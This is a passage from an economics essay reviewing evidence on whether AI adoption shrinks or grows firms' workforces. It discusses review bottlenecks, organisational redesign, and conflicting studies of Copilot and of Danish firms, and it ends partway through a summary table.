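Other evidence suggests that AI review has not yet removed the bottleneck. In Chen and Stratton's newer data, 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still wrote most of the reviews and comments. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI for review did not find it any easier to keep up with pull requests. This is only a correlation, and developers who are already overwhelmed may be the most likely to try AI review. But if the tools quickly solved the problem, a survey that large should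 probably have shown some benefit.

Respondents told Murphy-Hill that the most useful measures were giving review more time and staff, making authors check more before they submit, and saving reviewers' attention for what matters most. Human reviewers were also moving towards questions of design and purpose. These may be harder to hand to AI than finding errors, because the answers depend on what the company wants. I think AI will take over most routine checking within a few years, given how fast coding agents have improved, but I'm much less sure it will take over the decision to release something that could lose a customer's data.

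### What bottlenecks mean for headcount

Bottlenecks are not a reason to expect few job losses when a firm's sales are flat, although people often cite them as one. The table shows how many coders and reviewers the firm that started with 50 of each needs at different levels of sales. It again assumes that AI doubles the speed of coding, the elasticity is 0.25 and people can move between the two jobs.

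| Change in output | Coders | Reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| None | 28 | 46 | 74 |
| Up 35% | 37 | 63 | 100 |
| Up 50% | 41 | 70 | 111 |

With flat sales, the firm needs 26 fewer people, and nearly all the lost jobs are in coding. A forecaster who applied the doubling to the whole firm would predict 50 fewer. In this example, the bottleneck roughly halves the predicted loss and mostly protects the people who work there.

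If sales grow, the firm may need many more reviewers than before. At 50% growth, it employs 20 more reviewers and 9 fewer coders. A study of the coders alone would find that AI destroys jobs, while a study of the whole firm would find that it creates them.

Review protects jobs only until AI speeds it up too. If AI doubled the speed of both coding and review, the firm could make the same output with 50 people instead of 100, and it would have to sell twice as much to keep everyone. A reviewer's job can therefore become more valuable for several years and then lose value very quickly, and measuring the coding speedup would not predict the drop.

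Reviewers tend to be experienced, so this view fits the weak hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI. But most reviewers learn a system by writing parts of it, so a firm that stops hiring beginners because it has enough code may have too few people who can check the code a few years later.

The employment figures so far are consistent with a bottleneck, but also with many other explanations. In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, which they counted from LinkedIn profiles, and 13.8% in engineers.

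The limit for total staff allows a larger percentage loss among engineers, who are often a minority of the workforce. If they are a fifth of it, a firm could lose 13.8% of its engineers and shrink by only 2.8% overall. The example firm from earlier, which needed 92 engineers instead of 100 when its output stayed flat, would be well within both limits. So would a firm that moved its coders to review and cut nobody.

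## The case that firms must reorganise before jobs change

When AI speeds up a task, the time it saves each worker is usually too small to remove a whole job. At the example firm with 100 engineers, AI cuts the work needed per unit of output by 8%. If sales stay flat, each engineer gains 3.2 spare hours in a 40-hour week. A team of five then has 16 spare hours, less than half a job, so no team leader can give up an engineer. Across the firm, the spare time adds up to eight jobs, but managers can remove those jobs only by merging teams and spreading eight people's projects among the other 92.

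Economists who studied business computing in the 1980s and 1990s concluded that firms gained little from computers alone. Gains and staffing changes were larger when a firm also changed who did which tasks, who could make decisions, which skills it recruited for and what it sold. Demirer, Horton and colleagues, whose model of chained tasks was discussed earlier, expect AI's larger and longer-run effects to come from reorganised production too. If they are right, a firm that has only handed out AI tools will show little change in headcount for now.

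### Computers and the organisation of work

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt tested this idea on large American firms. They argued that computers, reorganised work, and new products and services are complements, meaning that each is worth more to a firm that has the others. For example, if computers alone would add 2 units to a firm's output and new job designs alone would add 1, then as complements they would add more than 3 together.

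The researchers measured organisation by surveying managers in the mid-1990s about how much their firms relied on self-managing teams and how much control employees had over the pace and method of their work. They then combined the answers with records of each firm's computers.

Firms that had more of one of the three changes tended to have more of the others. Firms that combined them were more productive and employed more skilled workers. Computers had a larger effect on the demand for labour in firms that had also reorganised their work.

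"Demand for labour" here mostly means the kind of worker a firm wants. A firm that replaces 20 clerks with 10 analysts has shifted towards skilled labour, and so has a firm that replaces them with 30 analysts. The study therefore supports a forecast that reorganising firms will change whom they employ, but it is much weaker evidence about how many people they will employ. Good managers may also be quicker both to buy computers and to reorganise, which would make the two look like complements even if neither made the other more effective.

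In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Hitt followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. When they compared each firm with itself one year earlier, computers added about as much to output as any other investment of the same cost. When they compared firms over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times greater. They attributed the difference to the slow, costly investments that firms make alongside computers, such as new procedures.

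Errors in the data could explain part of the gap between the one-year and seven-year comparisons. Records of a firm's computers contain mistakes, which can outweigh the small true change in a single year but matter less over seven years. The seven-year comparisons would then give the better estimate of computers' effect, but the gap would overstate how slowly the gains arrived.

### Valve-making plants

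Bresnahan and colleagues compared firms in very different industries, so many other things could explain why some did better. Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2007), in *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?*, avoided much of this problem by studying only valve-making plants. Plants that bought computer-controlled equipment worked faster and began making more customised valves.

The two changes fit together because the new equipment takes less time to set up for each order. Suppose a machine needs two hours of setup and then six minutes per valve. An order for 100 valves takes 12 hours, or 7.2 minutes per valve, and an order for 5 takes 2.5 hours, or 30 minutes per valve. If a new machine cuts setup to half an hour, the time per valve falls to 6.3 minutes on the large order and 12 minutes on the small one. These are reductions of about 13% and 60%, so the plant has a good reason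 to pursue customers who want small batches.

A forecaster who assumed the plant would keep filling large orders would predict 13% less labour per valve. If the plant switches entirely to orders of five, it needs 12 minutes per valve instead of 7.2, or 67% more labour, even though an order of any given size takes less time than it used to. Whether the plant then employs more people depends on how many small orders it wins.

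The adopting plants also wanted machine operators with better technical and problem-solving skills, and they introduced new personnel practices to support these skills. In *International Differences in the Adoption and Impact of New Information Technologies*, Bartel, Ichniowski and colleagues (2009) found the same combination in British valve plants, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to American management.

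### One bank and two job designs

For *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), Autor, Levy and Murnane spent 15 months interviewing staff at a large American bank they called Cabot Bank. In 1994 the bank introduced software that photographed cheques, so any authorised employee could see them on a screen. It also bought software that read the amounts. Two departments in the same building used the system, and their managers redesigned the jobs in opposite ways.

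The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits. Before 1994, a proof machine operator removed the staples from a bundle of cheques, typed in the amounts, checked the total against the deposit slip and tracked down any errors. The managers then adopted the equipment vendor's template, which split this work into narrow jobs. Some people now prepared the paper, others typed the amounts that the software couldn't read, and others investigated totals that didn't match. Passing an image from person to person costs almost nothing, but Autor and colleagues suspect that the old job had been broad because passing paper cheques was expensive.

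The upstairs department handled exceptions, the roughly 3% of cheques that needed individual attention, such as those written on an overdrawn account or cancelled by the customer. It had separate clerks for each type of problem. A customer short of cash might write several cheques and then cancel them, which could set three clerks searching for the same piece of paper. The customer might end up paying two fees by mistake, and nobody at the bank would know everything that had happened.

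The vice-president who ran the upstairs department wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". His managers asked the clerks what should change, and the clerks suggested dividing the work by customer, so that one person handled every problem on an account. Each clerk needed 80 hours of training.

| | Deposits (downstairs) | Exceptions (upstairs) |
|---|---|---|
| New job design | Several narrow jobs | One broad job |
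| Staff for the same amount of work | 67 to 53 per million cheques (−21%) | 650 to 470 per 65,000 exceptions (−28%) |
| Hourly pay before | $10.03 | $10.64 |
| Hourly pay after | $9.51 to $13.50, depending on the job | $13.50 on average |

The upstairs department reorganised before the imaging system was ready, and it then needed 530 clerks instead of 650 to handle the same 65,000 exceptions a day. The drop surprised the managers. A year after imaging arrived, the department had 470 clerks. The reorganisation therefore accounted for 120 of the 180 lost jobs, and the technology for the other 60.

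Suppose a researcher had run an uplift study upstairs, comparing clerks who used images with clerks who searched through paper. The fall from 530 to 470 clerks suggests that those with images would have been about 13% faster. Applying that speedup to the original 650 clerks gives a forecast of 576, over 100 more than the actual 470. The forecast leaves out the effect of the new job design, because clerks in both groups would have worked under it.

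The bank dismissed nobody. About 30% of the upstairs clerks left each year, or roughly 195 of the original 650, so the department could shrink by 120 in a year and still hire 75 people. Nearly all the lost jobs had belonged to people with only a high-school education. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Boston Fed, 2002), a shorter account by the same researchers, adds that the department began recruiting college graduates for the first time. This fits what Bresnahan and colleagues found across firms.

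Downstairs, total staff rose from 67 in 1988 to 148 in 1998 because the number of cheques nearly tripled. With the old methods, the department would have needed about 188 people. Most of the extra cheques came from smaller banks that Cabot had bought, so many of the added jobs probably replaced similar jobs elsewhere.

Managers had a choice about the design, and other banks installed imaging but kept separate clerks for each type of exception. Autor and colleagues think that the broad job suited exceptions work, where one customer's problems were often connected, and that competition might eventually push every bank towards the better design. Nobody measured how many clerks Cabot would have needed if it had kept the old jobs and only added imaging. The staffing figures come from the bank's own managers and cover only one bank.

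The case also fits slightly awkwardly with the idea that technology and reorganisation depend on each other, because two-thirds of the upstairs saving needed no new technology. The bank could have made that saving years earlier, but managers said they had been too busy absorbing the banks they had bought. Autor and colleagues suggest that the prospect of imaging may have made the effort seem worthwhile. Firms that reorganise around AI may likewise credit AI with savings that better job design would have delivered without it.

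### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning work takes money and time before it raises output. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting distortion in productivity statistics the productivity J-curve. Firms spend working hours on training, new procedures and reorganising data. Accountants record the hours as a cost but mostly don't record the results as an asset, so measured productivity dips at first. Later those unrecorded assets help the firm produce more, and measured productivity rises more than actual productivity does.

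Suppose a firm of 100 people makes 100 units a year. For two years, 10 of them work on redesigning the firm's processes, and the other 90 make 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although everyone is working as effectively as before. In the third year, with the redesign finished, the 100 people make 115 units, so measured productivity is 15% above its starting point. But the redesign took 20 person-years of work. If it lasts ten years, that is equivalent to two extra workers each year, and the true gain is 115 ÷ 102, or about 13%.

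By the same arithmetic, if customers want 100 units throughout, the firm needs 110 people during the redesign and 87 afterwards. A study that ended in the second year would find that adopting the technology raised employment by 10%, while one that began in the third would find that it reduced employment by 13%.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve in American factories. They used two Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021, along with performance data for tens of thousands of manufacturers. These factories used AI for tasks such as spotting faulty products, mostly before generative AI existed.

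Factories that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs, including machines and materials. A second method, meant to correct for firms choosing whether to adopt AI, gave a loss of about 44%. McElheran and colleagues do not regard that figure as typical, since it applies only to businesses whose decision to adopt depended on how much AI expertise they had. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

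Only part of the early losses was an accounting effect. Half-finished goods piled up in the factories, and firms bought more industrial robots. At older factories, about half of the productivity loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. Reorganising can therefore do harm if a firm drops routines that work, a risk the simple example leaves out.

The factories also cut staff in the short term, when the example firm would have been hiring. Over the four years, greater AI use was associated with 0.8% employment growth, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5%. The growth figures cover only surviving firms, so they exclude any that the early losses put out of business. A dip and recovery in productivity doesn't determine headcount along the way, because a firm short of cash during the dip may cut jobs that it later has to refill.

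### Redesigned jobs in advertisements

If firms are reorganising around AI, the jobs they advertise should be changing. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) examined 9.4 million American job advertisements published between January 2021 and June 2025. They used one language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and another to judge whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes without reducing quality. They then scored each advertisement from 0 to 1. One for a shop assistant scored 0.07, and one for a technical consultant who builds software scored 0.87.

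Average exposure can fall because firms advertise fewer exposed jobs, or because they take exposed tasks out of the jobs they still advertise. Let w be a type of job's share of all advertisements and E its average exposure. Each type is a combination of occupation, industry and seniority. The change since 2021 is then

ΔĒ = Σ Δw × E₀ + Σ w₀ × ΔE + Σ Δw × ΔE

The first sum measures hiring shifts between jobs, the second measures redesign within jobs, and the third measures the extra effect when both happen to the same type of job. Suppose half of all advertisements are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for cooks, with an exposure of 0.2, so the average is 0.50. Later, analysts make up 40% of advertisements and their exposure has dropped to 0.7, so the average is 0.40. Hiring shifts account for −0.06 of the change, redesign for −0.05 and the combination for +0.01.

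Average exposure in the real data rose until early 2022 and later fell below its 2021 level. From the third quarter of 2023, hiring shifts accounted for 52% of the change in exposure and redesign for 39%.

| Advertised jobs | Hiring shifts | Redesign | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Junior | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Intermediate | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 71% | 24% | 5% |

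Exposure scores for occupations usually come from a fixed list of tasks, so they don't capture how firms redesign jobs. Forecasts based on such a list will still include tasks that employers no longer ask people to do.

However, average exposure fell only from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards. If redesign produced about 40% of that fall, it lowered the average advertisement's exposure by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is evidence that employers have begun to adjust job descriptions, but the change is too small to be much evidence of a reorganised economy.

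Wang and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the change. Firms began moving away from exposed senior jobs in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT, which suggests that rising interest rates or the end of the pandemic boom played a part. The redesign figure is more convincing because it compares similar jobs, began to grow only in late 2023 and stayed much the same when the researchers removed shifts between industries. But an advertisement describes the job an employer has in mind, which may differ from the actual work. Employers may also have started using chatbots to write advertisements, which could change the wording without changing the job.

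### An experiment in finding uses for AI

Most of this evidence compares firms that chose to reorganise with firms that did not. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, instead ran a randomized experiment on 515 fast-growing startups. Every startup received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of how other companies had reorganised their production, teams and business models around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

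The startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other group, mainly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue. Both groups had the same tools, so the difference came from knowing where to use them.

The startups' demand for labour did not change, although they wanted 39.5% less outside investment than the control group. In the identity L = m × T ÷ a, L stayed the same because the startups' output and the work each person completed rose by about the same proportion. A forecast based only on the rise in revenue would have predicted hiring, while one based only on the rise in productivity would have predicted cuts.

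One field-services startup uses AI modules to do the work of a dispatcher, a bookkeeper, a scheduler and a debt collector, according to the Harvard institute. A startup can avoid creating these jobs, but an established company would have to merge or abolish jobs that people already hold to do the same.

The revenue gains were largest among the most successful tenth of firms, so the typical startup gained much less than the average. The programme also lasted only about ten weeks, too short for much hiring, and startups have few settled routines, job titles or layers of approval. The experiment is good evidence that firms miss valuable uses of AI when they have only the tools, but weaker evidence about how staffing changes when a bank or an insurer redesigns thousands of existing jobs.

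### What would count against the claim

Anyone who believes that firms must reorganise before jobs change can explain away a study that finds no effect of AI on headcount by saying that the firms have not reorganised yet. They can say the same if another study finds no effect five years later. Chen and Stratton's finding of no significant change in employment after firms adopted coding agents fits this view, but it fits equally well with AI having no effect on employment.

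To test the claim, researchers would need to predict which firms will change. That would require recording the job designs, approval rules and training of each firm that adopts AI, as Bresnahan and colleagues did for computers. Staffing should then change more in firms that have redesigned their work than in firms that use AI to a similar extent but have not. The change should also come after the redesign, regardless of when the firm bought the tools. If staffing had changed by the same amount in both groups after five to seven years, the period over which Brynjolfsson and Hitt found the largest gains from computers, the claim would be wrong for AI. A shorter period may be enough if firms reorganise faster around AI than they did around computers.

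The claim would also be wrong if firms that kept their old jobs and rules cut staff in proportion to the task speedup. Some evidence already goes against the strictest version, that nothing happens to jobs until firms reorganise. Firms dropped freelancers soon after ChatGPT appeared, and they can do that, or freeze hiring in anticipation of AI, without redesigning jobs.

Reorganisation can also happen without any visible effect on employment. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which Humlum and Vestergaard matched a survey of chatbot use to Danish government records. Workplaces that adopted chatbots reorganised tasks and created new AI-related roles, yet the effect on workers' earnings and hours was almost exactly zero. If the reorganisation was substantial, this result counts against the view that large staffing changes follow it. If it amounted to a few new duties, the result is a weak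 test of that view, so researchers need to measure how much each firm has changed.

Even a well-tested version of the claim does not predict whether employment will rise or fall. When Cabot Bank introduced a cheque-imaging system, staff fell by 28% in one department and more than doubled in the other, because the volume of work grew only in the second. Knowing whether a firm has reorganised mainly helps predict when jobs will change and which workers the firm will want.

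## Do firms that adopt AI grow or shrink?

The four explanations lead to different predictions. Firms that adopt AI should end up with fewer staff than similar firms without it if the amount of work is fixed, and with more if demand for cheaper output is strong. If bottlenecks or slow reorganisation are the explanation, staffing should change little for now.

Economists have begun to study this question using records of AI spending, software licences and payrolls, but their results conflict on whether firms that adopt AI grow or shrink. The studies define adoption differently and compare adopters with different firms, and both choices affect the results.

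### Growth at firms that spend heavily on AI

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked the payments that 21,559 American firms made through Ramp, a seller of spending software, to workforce records that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. Two of the three work for Ramp and the third works for Revelio. A firm counts as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least $100 on AI. This rule excludes one-off experiments, but a firm whose staff use only free chatbots counts as a non-adopter.

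The median adopter grew by 6.0% in the year before adopting AI, against 1.6% for firms that never adopted it, and 34% of adopters had venture capital, against 9.5% of those that never adopted. So Kharazian and colleagues mainly compared each adopter with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later did. They also split adopters by AI spending per employee in the first three months, and compared heavy spenders only with firms that became heavy spenders later.

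Over the two years after adoption, the heaviest-spending third of firms averaged 10.2% more staff than the comparison firms, and 12% more entry-level staff. The other two-thirds showed no significant change. The 10.2% figure therefore applies only to 1,664 firms with an average of 27 employees, where a 10% difference is fewer than three people.

Kharazian (2026) went further than the data allow in a newsletter about the results, *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*. The gap between heavy spenders and their comparison firms was about 7% six months after adoption, 21% after a year, 32% after eighteen months and 57% by the end of the second year, though few firms had been adopters for that long. The heavy spenders initially spent about $34 per employee per month on AI, or about $900 a month for a firm of 27. It is hard to believe that spending this little made firms 50% larger.

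New investment could explain much of the growth. Suppose a startup raises money in March, buys AI tools in April and hires for the next year and a half, and a similar startup does the same a year later. The second firm, a "later adopter", is a natural comparison for the first, but during the first year the two differ in funding as well as AI use. Comparing early with late adopters controls for lasting differences between firms, but not for events that trigger both AI spending and hiring.

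The checks for differences before adoption are also mixed. In 3 of the 11 months tested, heavy spenders had already diverged from the comparison firms by more than chance would easily explain. Chance alone would produce about 0.5 such months on average. The result is clearer in the information sector, which includes software, internet and media firms. Heavy spenders there grew by 13.4%, with no sign of earlier divergence. No other sector showed a significant gain.

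Kharazian attributes the growth to AI lowering fixed costs. A small firm without a finance or engineering team can now do some of that work, take on business it would have turned away, and hire people to handle it. This is plausible for software startups, which have the most elastic demand and the fewest old routines. Some of the growth may also come from firms bringing outside work in-house. Stevens, one of the three researchers, had earlier found that firms on Ramp were cutting spending on freelancers. A firm that replaces three part-time freelancers with one employee who uses AI raises its headcount while buying less labour.

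### A higher chance of hiring engineers

Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, also found more hiring. They work for LinkedIn and GitHub, which belong to Microsoft, the seller of Copilot. They followed about 26,000 firms from 2018 to 2024 and compared those that bought Copilot with similar firms that did not. Adopters were 3–5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mainly because they hired more entry-level engineers. Their new engineers also listed about 5% more skills outside programming, such as communication and project management, and no fewer coding skills.

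The outcome here is whether a firm hired at least one engineer that month, which is a poor guide to how many it hired. A firm that hires 12 engineers a year, all in January, counts as hiring in one month, while a firm that hires one a month counts as hiring in all twelve. A large firm could cut its hiring from 40 engineers a month to 20 without changing the outcome. The measure therefore mostly reflects changes at firms that hire engineers only occasionally.

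The effects were larger at firms where more engineers used Copilot, and there was no sign in a test using share prices that adopters were already on a better financial path. Neither check rules out selection, because a firm with big plans for its software might both buy more licences and hire more engineers. In *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, Mar Carpanelli, one of the researchers, told Amor that early adopters tend to be more technically mature and better resourced, and that the hiring gain partly reflects this. She also thought agents had changed the situation since 2025 and that the hiring result "deserves a fresh look with new data".

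*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that technology firms with advanced uses of AI employ many more people than other technology firms, while AI use and headcount have little connection in other sectors. But this compares the size of firms rather than their growth, and the pattern may exist because big technology companies were the first to build AI systems. Still, the data show no large contraction among heavy users up to 2025.

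### Firms that grow while exposed jobs shrink

Researchers can deal with selection by using an instrument, something that changes whether a firm adopts AI. They then look only at the part of adoption that the instrument causes, which is independent of the firm's own plans and prospects as long as the instrument has no other connection to how many people the firm employs.

Hampole and colleagues measured AI use by searching résumés for employees who were implementing AI systems, and they built an instrument from recruitment networks. Suppose an insurer often recruits from a certain retailer, and the retailer builds up a large AI team. Some of that team will later move to the insurer, which then uses more AI for reasons unrelated to its own prospects. But firms tend to recruit from similar firms, so a boom in one part of the economy could increase both the retailer's AI team and the insurer's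 total staff.

With this method, a one-standard-deviation rise in the average exposure of an occupation's tasks cut that occupation's share of a firm's employment by about 14%. But firms that used more AI also grew faster, which roughly offset the loss. The most exposed occupations gained slightly as a share of all employment. Some occupations with little exposure to AI, such as food preparation, lost share because their employers used little AI and grew more slowly.

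The data mostly predate generative AI, but they show how a study's conclusion can depend on its unit of comparison. A researcher comparing occupations inside one firm would conclude that AI reduces employment, while one comparing whole firms would conclude that AI raises it.

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, used a different instrument for more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. They assigned each European firm the adoption rate of comparable American firms, which can't depend on any one European firm's plans. They found that AI raised labour productivity by 4% and had no adverse effect on employment. However, the estimate would also include the effects of anything else that happened to the same type of firm on both continents, such as a slump in online advertising.

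### Two Danish studies with different answers

Denmark has unusually good data because the government records every wage payment each month and researchers can link these records to surveys of AI use. Two teams have used such linked data to track firms after the arrival of ChatGPT and reached conflicting results.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, customer support specialists and teachers. Their second survey, in late 2024, received 25,000 complete responses from 7,000 workplaces. They counted a workplace as an adopter if its workers reported that the employer encouraged chatbot use, as 43% did. Up to December 2024, total hours worked changed no differently at adopters than at other workplaces, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than 2% in either direction.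 Chen and Stratton's study of coding agents also found no significant change in employment.

In Denmark, early-career jobs declined in several of the exposed occupations, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found in America, but they declined no faster at workplaces that adopted AI. Adoption lowered the early-career share of employment at those workplaces by at most a third of a percentage point. Since 43% of workplaces adopted AI, adoption could explain at most about 0.14 points of a national decline of 0.6 points. The rest must have another cause. For example, firms may have frozen hiring in anticipation of AI, whether or not they used it.

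However, the contrast between the two groups was weak because many workers in both had used a chatbot at work. The share was 41% where the employer did nothing and 76% where the employer encouraged use but provided no tools or training. If the effect on hours is proportional to the share of workers who use chatbots, this 35-point gap captures only about a third of the effect of going from no users to all users. The 2% limit is then consistent with a full effect of up to about 6% (0.02 ÷ 0.35).

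Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, found a clear decline in employment at firms that adopted AI. They counted firms as adopters if they first reported using AI in 2023 in the official survey of firms' technology. Because adopters already differed from other firms, the researchers fitted a trend to each firm's employment in 2021 and 2022 and measured how far the firm departed from it. They then compared adopters with firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

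After two years, employment at adopters had fallen about 6% further behind its own trend than employment at other firms, and by late 2025 the gap was 11%. The whole gap comes from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which were about 15% behind, while larger adopters stayed on trend. The small firms recruited fewer people rather than dismissing more, and the number of workers with less than two years' service fell by about a quarter relative to trend. Employment at adopters was 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7% below in others. Wages did not respond to adoption.

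Bonin and colleagues write that they "do not claim to find causal effects". A firm's decisions about AI and staffing probably come from the same strategy. An owner who wants to run a leaner business may buy AI and stop replacing staff who leave, but would have left at least some of those jobs unfilled without AI. About half of the adopters reported that AI had not yet been profitable, so the tools were probably not yet doing the work of 15% of the staff.

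Firms can also fall behind their trend while still growing. Suppose adopters grew by 8% a year in 2021 and 2022, and other firms by 4%. The economy then cools, and growth halves for everyone. Over the next three years, adopters grow by 12% instead of the 24% their trend implied, leaving them 12 points behind. Other firms grow by 6% instead of 12%, leaving them 6 points behind. Under the method, adopters would appear to have lost 6 points relative to other firms, even though AI had no effect and adopters grew twice as fast throughout.

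The years 2021 and 2022 included an unusual hiring boom, so this is a real risk. Some evidence suggests that the boom doesn't fully explain the decline. *Prompting Change* (2026), an earlier version of the work, used data that began in 2018 and found a similar decline of about 8% over two years. Reweighting the comparison firms to resemble adopters increased the estimated decline to about 14%, so its size is less stable than its direction.

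### Why the Danish results differ

The different periods the two studies cover do not explain the conflict between them. The central bank's economists find that the gap had already reached 6% by early 2025, while Humlum and Vestergaard rule out a gap above 2% at almost the same date.

The two definitions of adoption identify different firms. Whether an employer encourages chatbot use is unrelated to its size, and all the firm characteristics that Humlum and Vestergaard measured explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. Adopters in the official survey are larger, have more educated staff and work in more exposed industries. *Who Adopts AI* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that size and digital infrastructure predict adoption in Danish surveys of firms. Because encouragement is less closely linked to firm characteristics, selection is a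 smaller worry for Humlum and Vestergaard, but encouraging chatbot use may also be a smaller change than deciding to use AI in the business.

The studies also differ in how long adopters had to adjust. Every adopter in the central bank's study began in 2023, so all had about two years by early 2025. Humlum and Vestergaard classified workplaces by what workers reported in late 2024, so their adopters could include an employer that began encouraging chatbots that summer and had only a few months to change its hiring. Including such recent adopters pulls the average effect towards zero.

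Finally, the central bank's study fits a separate trend to every firm, which makes its results sensitive to how each firm did in the boom. Humlum and Vestergaard allow only for a difference in trend between adopters as a group and non-adopters. The workplaces they study all employ people in highly exposed occupations, while the central bank's sample covers many industries.

On balance, the Danish evidence is against a large early effect of chatbots on total employment. It moderately supports the claim that small firms that adopted AI first hired more slowly, but how much of that slowdown AI caused is unknown.

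### Contract dates as an instrument

Raymond and Dillon have the most convincing answer so far to the selection problem, though it applies to one product and a limited set of firms. They studied 5,425 large customers of GitHub Enterprise, which companies use to store, review and release code. It is separate from Copilot, which went on sale to companies in January 2023. The firms average 8,292 employees and account for about 38% of American technology employment. A firm counts as an adopter from the first month it has a Copilot licence, and 62% had one by June 2025.

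A simple before-and-after comparison shows 1.8% more software engineers at firms that adopted Copilot. But between 2021 and 2022, before Copilot was on sale to companies, future adopters grew their engineering staff by 15.6%, and other firms by 10.3%. The 1.8% gain could easily be what remains of that earlier difference in growth.

Raymond and Dillon therefore used the dates when each firm's GitHub Enterprise contract came up for review. Purchasing departments at large companies must approve software for security and compliance, and a contract review is a natural time for GitHub to offer something new. The firms and GitHub had set these dates before Copilot went on sale, so a firm due for review in February 2023 got its offer about ten months earlier than one due in December, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans.

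The estimate takes three steps.

1. Twelve months after a review, the share of firms with Copilot was 19.3 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been.
2. Hiring of technical staff was 0.087 lower in logarithms, or about 8%, across all the reviewed firms.
3. If the review affected hiring only by getting firms to buy Copilot, the whole fall must have happened at the 19.3% of firms that bought it because of the review. Their hiring fell by 0.087 ÷ 0.193 = 0.45 in logarithms, which is 36%.

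The 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 65%, so the data are consistent with anything from a barely noticeable slowdown in recruitment to a collapse. The 36% on its own makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

This 36% fall is in hiring, so it can't be set against the 1.8% rise in headcount from the simple comparison. For hiring, the simple comparison gave results between −0.2% and +1.8%, depending on the controls used. Removing selection therefore changed the estimated effect on hiring from near zero to a large fall.

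### Which hiring fell

Hiring fell mainly in jobs that involve a lot of coding. Hiring of software engineers fell by about 35%, while hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers, who write less code, did not change detectably. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45%, with an interval from 1% to 85%. The underlying test of whether junior hiring fell more than senior hiring within the same firm narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.075).

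In their full paper of November 2026, Raymond and Dillon add that firms hired fewer early-career workers from outside but did not cut internal transfers. Demand shifted towards people with advanced degrees, more industry experience and knowledge of the firm. A forecaster might have inferred nearly the opposite from Microsoft's Copilot trial, in which junior developers gained most.

Two checks support the method. Firms did not start buying Copilot in the months just before their review, so they don't seem to have been preparing for it. Reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants and financial analysts, whose jobs are exposed to AI in general but not to Copilot. If reviews had led to wider cost-cutting, hiring in these jobs should have slowed too.

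The method is still fragile, because dividing by 0.193 multiplies any error by about five. Suppose a contract review makes managers count their engineers and licences, and this alone reduces technical hiring by 2%. The part due to Copilot is then 0.067 instead of 0.087, and the estimate drops from 36% to 29%. An 8% effect would reduce the estimate to about zero. That seems unlikely for a routine review, but the results for accountants and analysts can't rule it out, because their jobs don't involve GitHub licences.

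### Why headcount did not visibly fall

Raymond and Dillon found no change in separations and no detectable effect on technical headcount after 12 months. These results are arithmetically consistent with a 36% fall in hiring.

Before Copilot, the firms in the sample hired about 2.5% of their workforce each month and lost about 1.8%. At those rates, a firm with 100 technical staff hires about 30 people in a year, loses 22 and ends with 108. If buying Copilot gradually slows hiring until it is 36% lower by the twelfth month, the firm hires about 18% fewer people over the year, or about 5, and ends with 103.

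This firm has grown, but it has 5% fewer technical staff than it would have had without Copilot. Someone who saw only its headcount would count it as an adopter that expanded. The difference is also hard to detect in the study, because only 19 of every 100 reviewed firms bought Copilot as a result of the review. Averaged over all 100, the 5% gap becomes about 1%.

Firms review these contracts about once a year, so by early 2024 nearly all the contracts had been reviewed and few unreviewed ones remained for comparison. The instrument can therefore measure the effect in the first year, but not whether the firms later caught up on hiring or kept hiring less until the gap in headcount became clear.

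### Reconciling growth and decline

The table sets the main studies side by side.

| Study | Adopter | Comparison | Data end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian and colleagues | Spends $100 a month on AI for three months | Firms that adopt later | February 2026 | Headcount up 10.2% at heavy spenders, no change at others |
| Baird and colleagues | Buys Copilot | Similar firms without it | 2024 | 3–5% higher chance of hiring an engineer in a month |
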